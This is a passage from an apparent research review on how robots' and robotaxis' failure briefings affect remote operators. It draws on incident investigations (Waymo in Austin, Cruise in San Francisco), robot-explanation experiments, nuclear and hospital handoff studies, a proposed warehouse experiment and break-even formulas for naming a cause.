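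Lockup does not occur in every experiment. Schreuder and Mioch describe a study of simulated ship emergencies in which overloaded people switched between tasks too often rather than too rarely. They also describe experiments by Meij in which people switched more readily when the benefit was obvious, though some lockup remained. Lockup also varies between people. *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016) reports an experiment by Meike Jipp in which 85 students monitored a simulated airliner in which the autopilot failed and then an engine did. Those with better working memory turned to the engine sooner. Dehais and colleagues have also seen people persist with one task while operating a robot.

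In these experiments, the display showed the second problem as a blue symbol or an engine warning, whereas the person behind the robot triggers no warning. Lockup could make an operator slow to respond to an alarm about a bystander, but without an alarm the operator has to look for the bystander.

### How much a few seconds can matter

A simple model shows how losing time for a wider look could affect the operator's chance of seeing the person. Suppose the chance of spotting a hazard within t seconds of looking is:

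1 − exp(−t/5)

Here exp(−t/5) is the chance that the operator still hasn't seen the person after t seconds, and 5 is the average number of seconds it takes to see them. An operator who hasn't yet seen the person has about an 18 percent chance of doing so in the next second.

- With ten seconds of open scanning: 1 − exp(−10/5) = 86 percent.
- With three seconds left after checking the shelf: 1 − exp(−3/5) = 45 percent.

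The chance of missing the person rises about fourfold, from 14 to 55 percent. This result depends heavily on the five-second average, which is invented for illustration.

| Average time to spot the hazard | Chance in 3 seconds | Chance in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 5 seconds | 45% | 86% |
| 15 seconds | 18% | 49% |

A short look is enough to spot an obvious hazard, but even ten seconds may be too short to spot a person in dark clothing who is half hidden by a pallet.

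The model's figures apply only if the operator has a view of the person, such as from a ceiling camera. The robot's own camera faces the shelf, so an operator with only that picture has no chance of seeing the person, however long they look. If opening the other view takes two seconds, a ten-second look becomes eight seconds and the chance falls from 86 to 80 percent, while a three-second look becomes one second and the chance falls from 45 to 18 percent.

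The model also assumes that the operator is equally likely to spot the person in every second. Wolfe (2021) argues that visual search favours things near where the eyes are already looking, so someone who has been staring at the shelf may start in the wrong part of the picture. A more methodical operator might check every object once. Warden and colleagues calculate from an earlier experiment that people take about a third of a second to inspect and reject each object. At that speed, an operator facing 30 objects would check them all in ten seconds. In three seconds, the operator would check nine and have a 30 percent chance of reaching the person.

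Finally, the model covers only lost time and leaves out how operators react when the briefing doesn't mention a hazard. Suppose half of all operators assume this means there is no hazard and never open the ceiling camera. The overall chance of noticing the hazard with three seconds is then half of 45 percent, or about 23 percent. Giving everyone ten seconds raises it only to 43 percent, because extra time doesn't help operators who never open the camera.

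A briefing could also give the operator more time to look around. Suppose the operator has twelve seconds. Working out unaided that the box has caught might take nine of them, leaving three to look around, while confirming a correct briefing might take two, leaving ten. The same formula would then give 86 percent with the briefing and 45 percent without it. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) found a large saving of this kind among people monitoring about 50 aircraft with repeated interruptions. Those with an automatic log of important changes responded 57 percent faster than those with only the basic display, and missed none of the changes.

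When a system reports some hazards, the effort it saves the operator helps an unreported bystander only if the operator uses that effort to watch the rest of the scene. In Skitka's study, students with an aid had fewer events to find for themselves, but they did no better at the joystick task than students without one, and they missed more of the events that the aid did not report.

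## What is known from remote driving and robots?

There is very little direct evidence about how briefings affect remote operators. Investigators have published detailed accounts of two incidents in which a robotaxi did the wrong thing while remote staff were involved, but neither account shows that a briefing misled anyone. Two experiments have measured whether a robot's explanation of its failure helps people fix the problem, though neither was designed to test wrong explanations.

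### A yes-or-no question in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

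An oncoming robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. Three cars then passed the bus. The robotaxi sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, the agent answered "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The prompt suggested the right answer and the agent rejected it, so this is not a simple case of anchoring. The NTSB does not explain why the agent said no, what the agent could see, or whether the system allowed an answer such as "can't tell". One guess is that the passing cars made it look as if the bus's signals were off.

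The incident does show how a closed question, one that allows only yes or no, limits what a remote person has to judge. Here the agent had to give one answer to two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it was another vehicle, that the signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see them. The agent also wasn't asked whether it was safe to drive on, and could have answered correctly without checking whether a child was about to cross, yet the car started moving after the answer.

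Waymo's software can reject advice from remote staff, but in Austin it did not reject the wrong answer, even though the car had already stopped for the bus. This safeguard may therefore offer little protection when the car requests help because its software cannot identify something with confidence.

The agent's answer may not have been the only cause. Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025 over a software defect that could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, as did the one on January 12.

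The NTSB's published account does not yet name a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Audacy reports that the agency is also examining a March 25 incident in which a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how often remote staff give wrong answers. As Koopman points out, most of the school bus reports come from Austin because the buses there carry cameras that record violations. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to say.

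### A pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise later said that the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines timelines from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, which both investigated the crash.

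| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car acted on a wrong diagnosis and moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, which left a remote operator no time to question the diagnosis. If staff connected at the five-second mark, they had less than four seconds to understand the scene and intervene. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision instead of moving by itself.

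The car's bodywork partly hid the woman from its laser sensors at the moment of impact. A side camera could see her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. A wheel was then spinning against her leg, which the car's systems registered as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to Luu's notes on the investigation. This second wrong diagnosis happened to help, because it made the car stop early instead of continuing for up to 100 feet.

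If the car had written a handover briefing at that point, "Side collision. Wheel-speed sensor fault. Vehicle stopped." would have been a fair summary of its software's conclusions. But the briefing would have given two wrong causes and omitted the woman under the car.

### What Cruise's remote staff saw and heard

The car first sent the remote centre in Arizona a three-second video of the collision, with sound. Three minutes after the crash, it sent a silent 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Staff also had the live connection.

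A Cruise employee interviewed remote staff about a week later. According to the employee's notes, one operator saw the pedestrian land on the car's hood and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts, because one operator declined an interview and the other did not reply. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite establish that, since someone could hear bumps and see a car pull over without realising that a person was underneath.

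The evidence about the timing also conflicts. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote in a message the next morning, quoted by Luu, that the car had moved before remote staff connected. In Koopman's timeline, they connected while it was still moving.

Mathews (2024) reports in *Fortune* that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. It is therefore unknown whether anyone on the team read the label "side collision" or was influenced by it.

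The origin of another label, "minor collision", is also unclear. Quinn Emanuel attributes it to the remote staff, which would make the error theirs. But Luu quotes meeting notes with the phrase "Detected as a minor collision", which could mean that the car's software produced the label. In that case, people at Cruise may have repeated a machine's diagnosis, which would be diagnostic momentum. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor 20 minutes after it happened, when firefighters had already begun freeing the woman with heavy rescue tools. The team did not raise the rating for more than an hour and a half.

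People at the scene had the information the car lacked. Emergency responders told remote staff several times over the car's communication link to keep it parked. An operator who knew only about a side collision could have had a good reason to move the car out of traffic.

The evidence of a narrowed search is better for Cruise's managers, who were not operating the car. The 14-second video correctly showed another driver hitting the woman first. Early news stories had left that driver out, and Quinn Emanuel found that managers became fixated on correcting those stories. Shortly after midnight, press staff drafted a statement that the car had come to "a complete stop" immediately after hitting her. They did not know this was wrong.

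At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. He had worked this out from data at the remote centre, and Quinn Emanuel found no Cruise employee who had looked at that data before him. As in the bystander version of the warehouse case, people had a true explanation that did not include the danger they missed.

The comparison has limits because Cruise also had a commercial reason to focus on the other driver. Its press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" statement after they knew the car had moved again, which a failure of attention cannot explain.

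Tesla has also reported crashes that happened while remote operators were controlling its cars. The reports do not describe what information those operators had received.

### When a robot explains its failure

Unlike accident investigations, experiments can control what people are told. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed people a simulated robot that was supposed to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The 70 participants in the analysis were not robotics experts. Each saw six failures without an explanation, then twelve more with one of four types of explanation or none.

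The simplest explanation named only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." A second type added the reason, for instance that the object was hidden from view. The other two also mentioned the last step the robot had completed, one with the reason and one without. Participants had to identify the cause of each failure and suggest a fix.

People given the reason for a failure improved more at identifying causes than those who had no explanation or heard only which action had failed. They also improved more at choosing a fix than people with no explanation. Explanations that combined the reason with the last completed step worked best overall, and were especially useful for internal faults that did not show in the pictures. A correct briefing could therefore help most when an operator can't see the problem, such as an overheated motor.

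Identifying a cause is easy when the explanation has just stated it, so the improvement in choosing a fix is better evidence that the explanations were useful. Each failure also had only one cause, and participants did not have to look for other dangers.

All the explanations in this experiment were correct. Das and colleagues then trained a language-generating model to write explanations, and tested it on failures in a simulated office. Ten trained versions gave the right explanation about 82 percent of the time on average. People who read explanations from the best version did about as well as those who read correct explanations written by hand.

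That second experiment may have included some wrong explanations by accident. At 82 percent accuracy, a participant would see about two wrong explanations in twelve, though the best version may have made fewer errors. Das and colleagues did not separately analyse how people responded to the errors. With 12 to 15 people in each group, the similar overall results do not show that wrong explanations were harmless.

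In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 participants worked beside a real robot to put household objects on a shelf over four rounds. When the robot failed, it explained the failure aloud and asked for help. A low-level explanation was "I can't carry the object", a medium one added that the object was too heavy for the robot's arm, and a high one also mentioned that the robot had managed to pick the object up.

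More detailed explanations did not always help. When the robot could not carry an object in the first round, 9 of 11 people resolved the problem after a low-level explanation, 6 of 11 after a medium one and 32 of 33 after a high one. The difference between medium and high is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between low and medium could be. The wording of the request for help also changed between levels, so adding the cause of the failure may not be why people did worse with the medium explanation. By the third round, everyone still getting medium explanations resolved this kind of failure.

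Another problem was that the robot couldn't reach the place where an object belonged. Only 2 of 11 people given a low-level explanation resolved this in the first round, compared with 20 of 33 given a high-level one. The low-level explanation left out the cause. Khanna and colleagues think people therefore understood that the robot had failed but not that the lower shelf was out of its reach, so they wrongly put the object on the upper shelf.

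Despite these differences, people were similarly satisfied with the explanations at all three levels after the first round, so asking operators whether they like their briefings may not show which briefings work.

Khanna and colleagues did not test a wrong explanation or add an unrelated hazard. Both experiments give some support for including a correct cause in a briefing, but neither measures the harm from a wrong cause or whether a correct one makes people overlook something else.

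### An experiment that could fill the gap

One experiment could measure both kinds of harm. Participants would take over a simulated warehouse robot after a correct briefing, an incorrect one or none. In half of the cases, someone would be kneeling behind the robot, outside its sensors' view but visible on a ceiling camera, which makes six groups in all. Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment that separates two biases about causes. This one would also test whether people notice a danger unrelated to the cause.

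Everyone would get a basic notice that the robot had stopped. In each group, the robot would have stopped because the box caught for half of the participants and because the motor overheated for the other half. The message "Box caught on shelf lip" would then be right for some people and wrong for others, so differences between the two messages could not explain the result. Staal, Alsma and colleagues used a similar design with doctors.

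| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Right briefing and no briefing, with a person behind the robot | Whether a correct cause makes people miss another danger |
| Wrong briefing and right briefing, with a person behind the robot | Whether a wrong cause makes them miss it more often |
| Wrong briefing and no briefing, with nobody behind the robot | How much a wrong cause delays the repair |

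The experimenters would record four things:

- **Hazard detection:** whether the participant reports the person before moving the robot.
- **False alarms:** how often participants report a person when nobody is there. Without this measure, someone who always reported a person would get a perfect score.
- **First look outside the named area:** how long it takes before the participant looks away from the part of the scene that the briefing mentions. Eye tracking could measure this, as could a log of when they open the ceiling camera. Participants without a briefing need the same reference area, such as the shelf, for a fair comparison.
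- **Time to a safe action:** how long the participant takes to do something that the experimenters have defined in advance as safe. With a person behind the robot, that could mean keeping the robot still and sounding a warning. With nobody there, it could mean the correct repair.

The time limit would have to be more generous than in the South African anaesthesia study, or a delay could go unnoticed.

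Each participant should encounter the hidden person only once, because someone who has found one is likely to check for another. To make the task closer to real work, participants could first handle a series of ordinary stops, with correct briefings for those in the briefing groups.

### How many people the experiment would need

Suppose that 80 percent of people without a briefing notice the person, and that a briefing reduces this to 60 percent. That fall is about as large as the effect in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues with arrows and a nuclear device. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

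n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent. The value 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as the test's power.

- Variation within the two groups: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.40.
- Squared difference between the rates: 0.2² = 0.04.
- People per group: 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04 = 78.4, or 79 after rounding up.

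A slightly different version of the formula gives 82, so about 80 people per group is a reasonable target. Six groups would require 480 people.

The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Fall in detection | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 50% | 36 |
| From 80% to 60% | 79 |
| From 80% to 70% | 291 |

The last row may be the realistic one, because Warden got weaker results when repeating the test by Yeh and colleagues. Comparing all three briefing conditions with one another would also require more people. With the false-positive limit tightened to allow for the extra comparisons, the experimenters would need about 105 people per group to detect a fall from 80 to 60 percent.

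An experiment with 11 people per group, as in most of the comparisons by Khanna and colleagues, would detect that fall less than one time in five. A small study that found no effect of briefings on hazard detection would therefore be very weak evidence that briefings are safe.

Finding enough professional operators would be hard, since even Waymo had only about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time in early 2026. Researchers could run the full experiment with trained students, then use professionals from several companies to repeat the most important comparison, which is between a correct briefing and no briefing when a person is behind the robot. That comparison would need about 160 operators to detect a fall from 80 to 60 percent.

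## Would operators do better with no briefing?

Operators would probably not do better with no briefing. They would miss facts that may no longer be visible and have to spend time working out the rest. Leaving out only the stated cause of the problem is more promising, but whether it helps depends on how often that cause is right and how well operators manage without it. The evidence comes from nuclear control rooms and hospitals, so it applies to robot operators only by analogy.

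### People who saw what the crew had missed

The argument for giving no briefing begins with crews who kept to a wrong explanation. *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (Woods, Roth and Pople, 1987), a report for the US nuclear regulator, lists failure to revise an explanation as a major form of error among nuclear plant operators, citing a 1984 analysis by Woods. The evidence that a fresh point of view helps comes from a 1987 synthesis of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies, which Woods and colleagues cite in *Behind Human Error*. In those studies, when someone had misread the state of the plant, other crew members made most of the corrections.

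The best-known example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, but the operators believed it had closed. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, mention the accident as an apparent case of fixation. In the usual account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift looked at the readings, suspected the valve, and helped get a second valve on the same line closed. By then the leak had lasted more than two hours.

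Neither the synthesis nor the accident shows that a briefing would have spoiled this fresh view. The "other crew members" may have heard the same alarms and discussion as the person they corrected, so they may have brought a second point of view while being just as well informed. The supervisor at Three Mile Island also had two hours of extra evidence, and one episode can't show whether a briefing would have made the supervisor less likely to suspect the valve.

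Counting only corrected mistakes also favors newcomers. A newcomer could talk a crew out of a correct diagnosis, but a study of how wrong diagnoses get corrected would not record it.

Crews do not always need outside help. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) analysed 38 runs in which crews from two nuclear plants faced emergencies that their written procedures did not fully cover. Most crews performed well, but in each scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10 percent, had difficulty identifying the source of the problem. Some crews caught their own errors by asking whether the procedure was taking them where they needed to go, although these may have been errors in choosing steps rather than wrong explanations of a fault.

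### New people who did not help

During an emergency at the Ginna nuclear plant in 1982, a separate support centre had a full staff available to help the crew. According to Woods, Roth and Pople, nearly all of them spent about 90 minutes on a single difficult decision that the crew was already facing, and they failed to notice other abnormal conditions that needed correcting.

A person with a fresh view may also need someone to tell them where to look. Woods, Roth and Pople describe a simulated accident in which a steam generator tube had ruptured, but a power failure had disabled the radiation reading that would normally have revealed it. One operator puzzled for several minutes over falling pressure and water level, then asked a colleague who was watching a different part of the control board, "do you see anything funny about the steam generators?" The colleague noticed clear evidence of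 the fault on his own displays only after he was asked.

The colleague had the right instruments in front of him and no wrong theory to defend, but that wasn't enough. A question that directed him to a place without naming a fault did help. It worked partly because the first operator had guessed the right place, so a question about the wrong equipment might have wasted time, just as a wrong diagnosis could.

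### Evidence that disappears before the operator arrives

A newcomer can see only the evidence that remains. Woods, Roth and Pople give the example of a break in a reactor's cooling system. Pressure and water level fall at first, then rise again when emergency pumps start. Someone who arrives at that point sees the readings rising, and needs to know about the earlier fall to understand that the pumps are adding water faster than it escapes through the break. That fall was the clearest evidence of the break, though abnormal conditions in the building around the reactor would still offer a clue.

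A related problem occurs when an automatic system compensates for a fault until it no longer can. Woods and colleagues note that people who miss the slow decline may think the trouble began with the final collapse. An incoming operator is especially likely to make this mistake, because people often ask for help only after the collapse.

In the motor version of the warehouse case, the overheated shoulder motor starts cooling as soon as the arm stops. An unbriefed operator who connects a few minutes later and checks the temperature may find a normal reading and wrongly rule out overheating. One recorded fact, such as "shoulder motor at 95°C when arm stopped", would prevent this.

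Hearing a diagnosis also does not always stop a newcomer from questioning it. Woods and colleagues recount a shift change during the Apollo 13 mission, after an explosion had damaged the spacecraft's oxygen supply. Controllers wanted to close a valve feeding one of the fuel cells, which would be hard to undo. Glynn Lunney, ten minutes into his shift as flight director, asked repeatedly whether they were sure and whether the falling pressure might be levelling off. The controller responsible checked with his team again, they all agreed, and Lunney approved the step. Lunney later described himself as "stalling". However, he could question a room full of specialists, while a remote operator may have only a line of text.

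### What structured handoffs achieve in hospitals

Hospitals have tested better briefings on a large scale. The most thoroughly studied method is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. After testing a similar method on two children's wards, Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for children's doctors and compared error rates before and after. The table gives the results as reported in *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of research up to mid-2024 from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A preventable adverse event is harm from medical care that better care would have avoided.

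| Study | Admissions | Errors per 100 admissions | Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, 2013 | 1,255 | 33.8 before, 18.3 after | 3.3 before, 1.5 after |
| I-PASS, 2014 | 10,740 | 24.5 before, 18.8 after | 4.7 before, 3.3 after |

In the larger study, errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. But three of the nine sites had no statistically significant fall in errors, and one had more errors afterwards.

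These studies compared one period with a later one, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed. Besides a checklist, the programme included a two-hour workshop, role-playing, a computer course, senior doctors who observed handoffs and gave feedback, and a campaign to change the hospital's culture. The results therefore don't show how much the content of the handoff mattered.

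AHRQ found two randomised trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant effect on patients. Their measures included length of stay and preventable deaths, which a better handoff would be less likely to change than the number of errors. Most of the favourable evidence comes from the team that developed the method. AHRQ nevertheless has moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. It raised its rating from low, partly because there is a good theory of why the method should work and because similar practices have helped in fields such as aviation.

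AHRQ rates the certainty of the evidence for SBAR, the four-heading template, as low. In a German trial, intensive-care doctors used an extended SBAR checklist on a tablet during some periods and an unrelated checklist during others. Among 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two checklists.

Passing on information in an organised way probably prevents some mistakes. Purely spoken handovers can lose a lot of information, which makes the case for this stronger than it would be from the trials alone. The studies that timed handoffs found little or no increase in their length.

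But the hospital studies compare ordinary briefings with better ones, not with no briefing, because doctors handed over their patients both before and after I-PASS was introduced. The studies also do not isolate the effect of naming a cause. A doctor's summary would normally include the diagnosis under either system, and the researchers did not vary whether it was included or correct. I-PASS could therefore reduce the number of forgotten blood tests without making doctors any less likely to pass on a wrong diagnosis.

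### How often must a named cause be right?

Whether to name a cause depends on four quantities:

- c is the success rate of people who receive a correct cause.
- w is the success rate of people who receive a wrong cause.
- n is the success rate of people who receive no cause.
- q is the share of briefings in which the named cause is correct.

If every briefing names a cause, a share q of operators succeed at rate c and the rest succeed at rate w. The overall success rate is therefore:

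qc + (1 − q)w

Naming a cause helps when this is greater than n. Subtracting w from both sides gives q(c − w) > n − w. As long as a correct cause works better than a wrong one, dividing by c − w gives the break-even accuracy:

q > (n − w) ÷ (c − w)

This is the calculation used earlier for the melanoma task, rewritten in terms of success rates.

In Meyer's experiment with the simulated heart attack, each group had 52 students. Of these, 48 were right with no diagnosis, 49 with the correct one and 14 with the wrong one. The break-even accuracy is therefore (48 − 14) ÷ (49 − 14), or 97 percent. A family doctor who was right 90 percent of the time would have done these students more harm than good by naming an illness.

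The break-even figure is so high because the students did well unaided. Compared with that unaided group, one more student out of 52 succeeded after hearing a correct diagnosis, and 34 fewer succeeded after hearing a wrong one. The figure is also sensitive to a single student's result. With one fewer success in the group that heard the correct diagnosis, it would have been 100 percent, and with one more it would have been 94 percent.

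Suppose the problem is hard to diagnose from a camera picture. With invented rates of 50 percent when the briefing gives no cause, 90 percent when it gives the correct cause and 30 percent when it gives a wrong one, the break-even is (50 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 33 percent. A diagnosis would then be worth giving even if it were wrong more often than right, provided it was right more than 33 percent of the time. The table adds two other cases from experiments described earlier.

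| Who diagnosed what | No cause | Correct cause | Wrong cause | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer's students, heart attack | 92% | 94% | 27% | 97% |
| Meyer's physicians, heart attack | 95% | Not tested | 65% | At least 86% |
| Manzey's students, life-support faults | 91% | Nearly 100% | 57% at most | About 79% or more |
| Invented robot operators | 50% | 90% | 30% | 33% |

For the physicians, the formula gives a break-even of 86 percent if everyone who hears a correct diagnosis gets it right. A lower success rate would raise the break-even. Manzey's aid was right in 18 of 19 cases, or 95 percent. That is well above the break-even if most people who rejected its one wrong diagnosis then found the right one.

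We can't calculate a break-even error rate from the referral letters Staal and Speelman gave to interns, because the interns did slightly better with a wrong suggestion than with none. That difference was probably due to chance, but taken literally it would mean that a suggestion helps however often it is wrong.

Robot diagnoses vary enough in accuracy to change whether a briefing helps. Pathak and Krishna's best diagnoses were 99 percent right from force measurements and 55 percent right from camera images, both above the 33 percent needed for a briefing to help the invented operators. If operators were as good unaided, and as easily misled, as Meyer's students, only the diagnosis from force measurements would be worth passing on. A company could measure all four quantities in a simulator for each type of failure before deciding which causes its robots should name.

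### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that operators with no briefing do equally well on the cases the robot gets right and the ones it gets wrong. But the robot may get the hard cases wrong, and operators would often fail on those even with no briefing. A wrong cause would then do less damage than the formula implies, and the true break-even would be lower.

It doesn't account for speed either. Someone who finds the fault in ten seconds and someone who needs four minutes both count as successes. For a car standing in a traffic lane, a better definition of success would be a safe action within a time limit. Suppose, for illustration, that only 60 percent of Meyer's students had named the heart attack within the first minute without being given a diagnosis, and that the other two rates stayed at 94 and 27 percent. The break-even would fall from 97 percent to (60 − 27) ÷ (94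 − 27), or 49 percent.

By contrast, unequal harm raises the break-even point, as it did in the earlier calculation. If a failure caused by a wrong briefing does ten times as much harm as one that a correct briefing prevents, the invented operators' break-even point rises from 33 percent to (10 × 20) ÷ (40 + 10 × 20), or 83 percent.

A danger that the system never detected does not fit into the formula at all, because better diagnosis does nothing to reduce it. Take 1,000 stops in which the robot names the right cause every time, and let someone be behind the robot in 20 of them. Assume that operators notice the person 80 percent of the time without a named cause and 60 percent of the time with one. Using the invented repair rates as well, the results would be:

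| In 1,000 stops | No named cause | Correct cause every time |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs | 500 | 900 |
| People not noticed | 4 | 8 |

The perfect diagnostic system adds 400 repairs and leaves four more people unnoticed. It is a clear success by the formula. Whether a company should accept that trade-off depends on how often an unnoticed person gets hurt and whether other safeguards would stop the robot. The fall from 80 to 60 percent is an assumption, and the real effect could be much smaller or zero.

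Finally, the success rates change as operators learn how reliable the briefing is. People who had seen Manzey's aid fail were much less likely to accept its next wrong diagnosis, so each error may mislead people less when the briefing is wrong fairly often than when it is almost always right. It is therefore risky to measure w with new users and apply it to operators with a year of experience.

In theory, an operator who knew exactly how reliable each briefing was could never do worse by receiving one, because they could ignore it whenever it wasn't worth following. In practice, people find it hard to ignore what they've been told. Some nuclear plants have told operators to make no diagnosis for the first five minutes after an automatic shutdown, partly to avoid wrong first impressions. Woods, Roth and Pople leave open whether this rule helps, since people have trouble suppressing the knowledge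 that a signal brings to mind. An operator who read "Box caught on shelf lip" would have the same trouble disregarding it. An unbriefed operator would also have trouble setting aside the diagnosis they start to form when they first see the shelf.

### Leaving out the cause but keeping the facts

Meyer's students who heard no diagnosis still had a briefing, because they knew the patient's symptoms and that a family doctor had judged the problem an emergency. Their 92 percent success rate is therefore evidence for a briefing that names no cause, but it doesn't show how they would have done with no information. To judge whether operators do better with no briefing, a designer would need the success rate of operators who receive only a connection to the robot.

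We have good reason to expect that rate to be lower. The handoff studies suggest that organised information prevents errors, and the automatic log that helped aircraft monitors respond faster contained a record of events but no theory about their cause.

A company that distrusts its robot's diagnoses can therefore delete "Box caught on shelf lip" and keep "Right arm stopped during lift", along with the motor temperature and wrist-sensor reading from that moment. It would also have to delete "Step back and lift again", because an operator who reads that instruction can easily infer that the box is caught, and may back the robot up without looking behind it.

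## Does it help to state what is unknown?

Stating what is unknown seems to help when the statement is specific and accurate, but doubts about correct information can make people reject it. The evidence comes from experiments in which people judged an AI's work, or students and doctors assessed patients. None tested whether people find a hazard more often after reading that a robot could not sense the area containing the hazard.

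A company could change "Box caught on shelf lip" in four ways, each meant to counter different errors.

| Change | Example | Errors it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Softer wording | "Hypothesis: box caught on shelf lip" | Anchoring, diagnostic momentum |
| Stated probability | "60% likely: box caught on shelf lip" | Giving the named cause too much weight |
| List of alternatives | "Box caught, motor overheated or grip slipped" | Premature closure, confirmation bias |
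| Statement of what the robot did not sense or check | "No sensor covers the floor behind the robot" | Omission errors |

Softer wording, probabilities and alternatives all concern why the arm stopped. The person behind the robot did not cause the stop, so only a statement about missing sensor coverage directly addresses the danger to that person.

### "Hypothesis" instead of "diagnosis"

Doctors often write down a diagnosis without expressing doubt. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, examined 850 admission records from a London hospital. In 309 (74 percent) of the 420 records that gave a single diagnosis, the doctor expressed no uncertainty. Some of these entries were symptoms or laboratory results, which need no hedge. Even without them, doctors expressed no uncertainty in at least two-thirds of the diagnoses of a specific condition.

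An experiment at a large American medical school tested whether different wording would make the receiver of a handoff less certain. Students received hypothetical handoffs from an emergency department to a ward. One version called the emergency doctor's conclusion a "diagnosis", and the others replaced that word.

| Wording | Average anxiety about uncertainty (scale of 5 to 30) |
|---|---|
| "Diagnosis" | 15.5 |
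| "Working diagnosis", with a short list of alternatives | 16.0 |
| "Probability of 60%" | 17.2 |
| "Hypothesis" | 19.2 |

Only "hypothesis" produced reliably more anxiety than "diagnosis". No wording changed the students' doubts about the patient, such as whether they thought the diagnosis was wrong or wanted more tests.

The experiment measured feelings and opinions, not accuracy. Even the anxiety result is hard to interpret, because most of the questions were about how students feel about uncertainty in general, which one word in a handoff should hardly affect. An operator who reads "Hypothesis: box caught on shelf lip" might feel uneasy but still not check the motor.

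### When an AI admits doubt

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the effect of stating doubts in a situation closer to remote operation. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place and the AI reported what it had done. Participants then chose whether to accept the move. The AI had picked the right piece about 36 percent of the time, and most participants could not see its board.

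| What participants received | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubts added only to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubts added when the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The precise description helped people reject wrong moves and did not worsen their decisions on right ones. This is good evidence for putting observations in a briefing, since the description only reported what the AI had done.

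Adding doubts to wrong moves helped further, but the experimenters could do this only because they knew which moves were wrong. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which moves got doubts, some correct moves got them too, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87 to 49 percent. Overall, adding these doubts was not reliably better or worse than giving the description alone. Participants judged recordings, so they could not ask the AI questions.

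Other experiments also give mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered questions, read an AI's advice and answered again. On law-school reasoning questions, people whose first answer differed from wrong advice switched to it 56 percent of the time when it had no warning, 44 percent when it ended with a reminder to verify it, and 38 percent when uncertain words were highlighted. They switched to right advice 66 percent of the time with no warning, 71 percent with the reminder and 52 percent with the highlighting, though these differences could be due to chance. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, neither warning reliably helped people tell good advice from bad.

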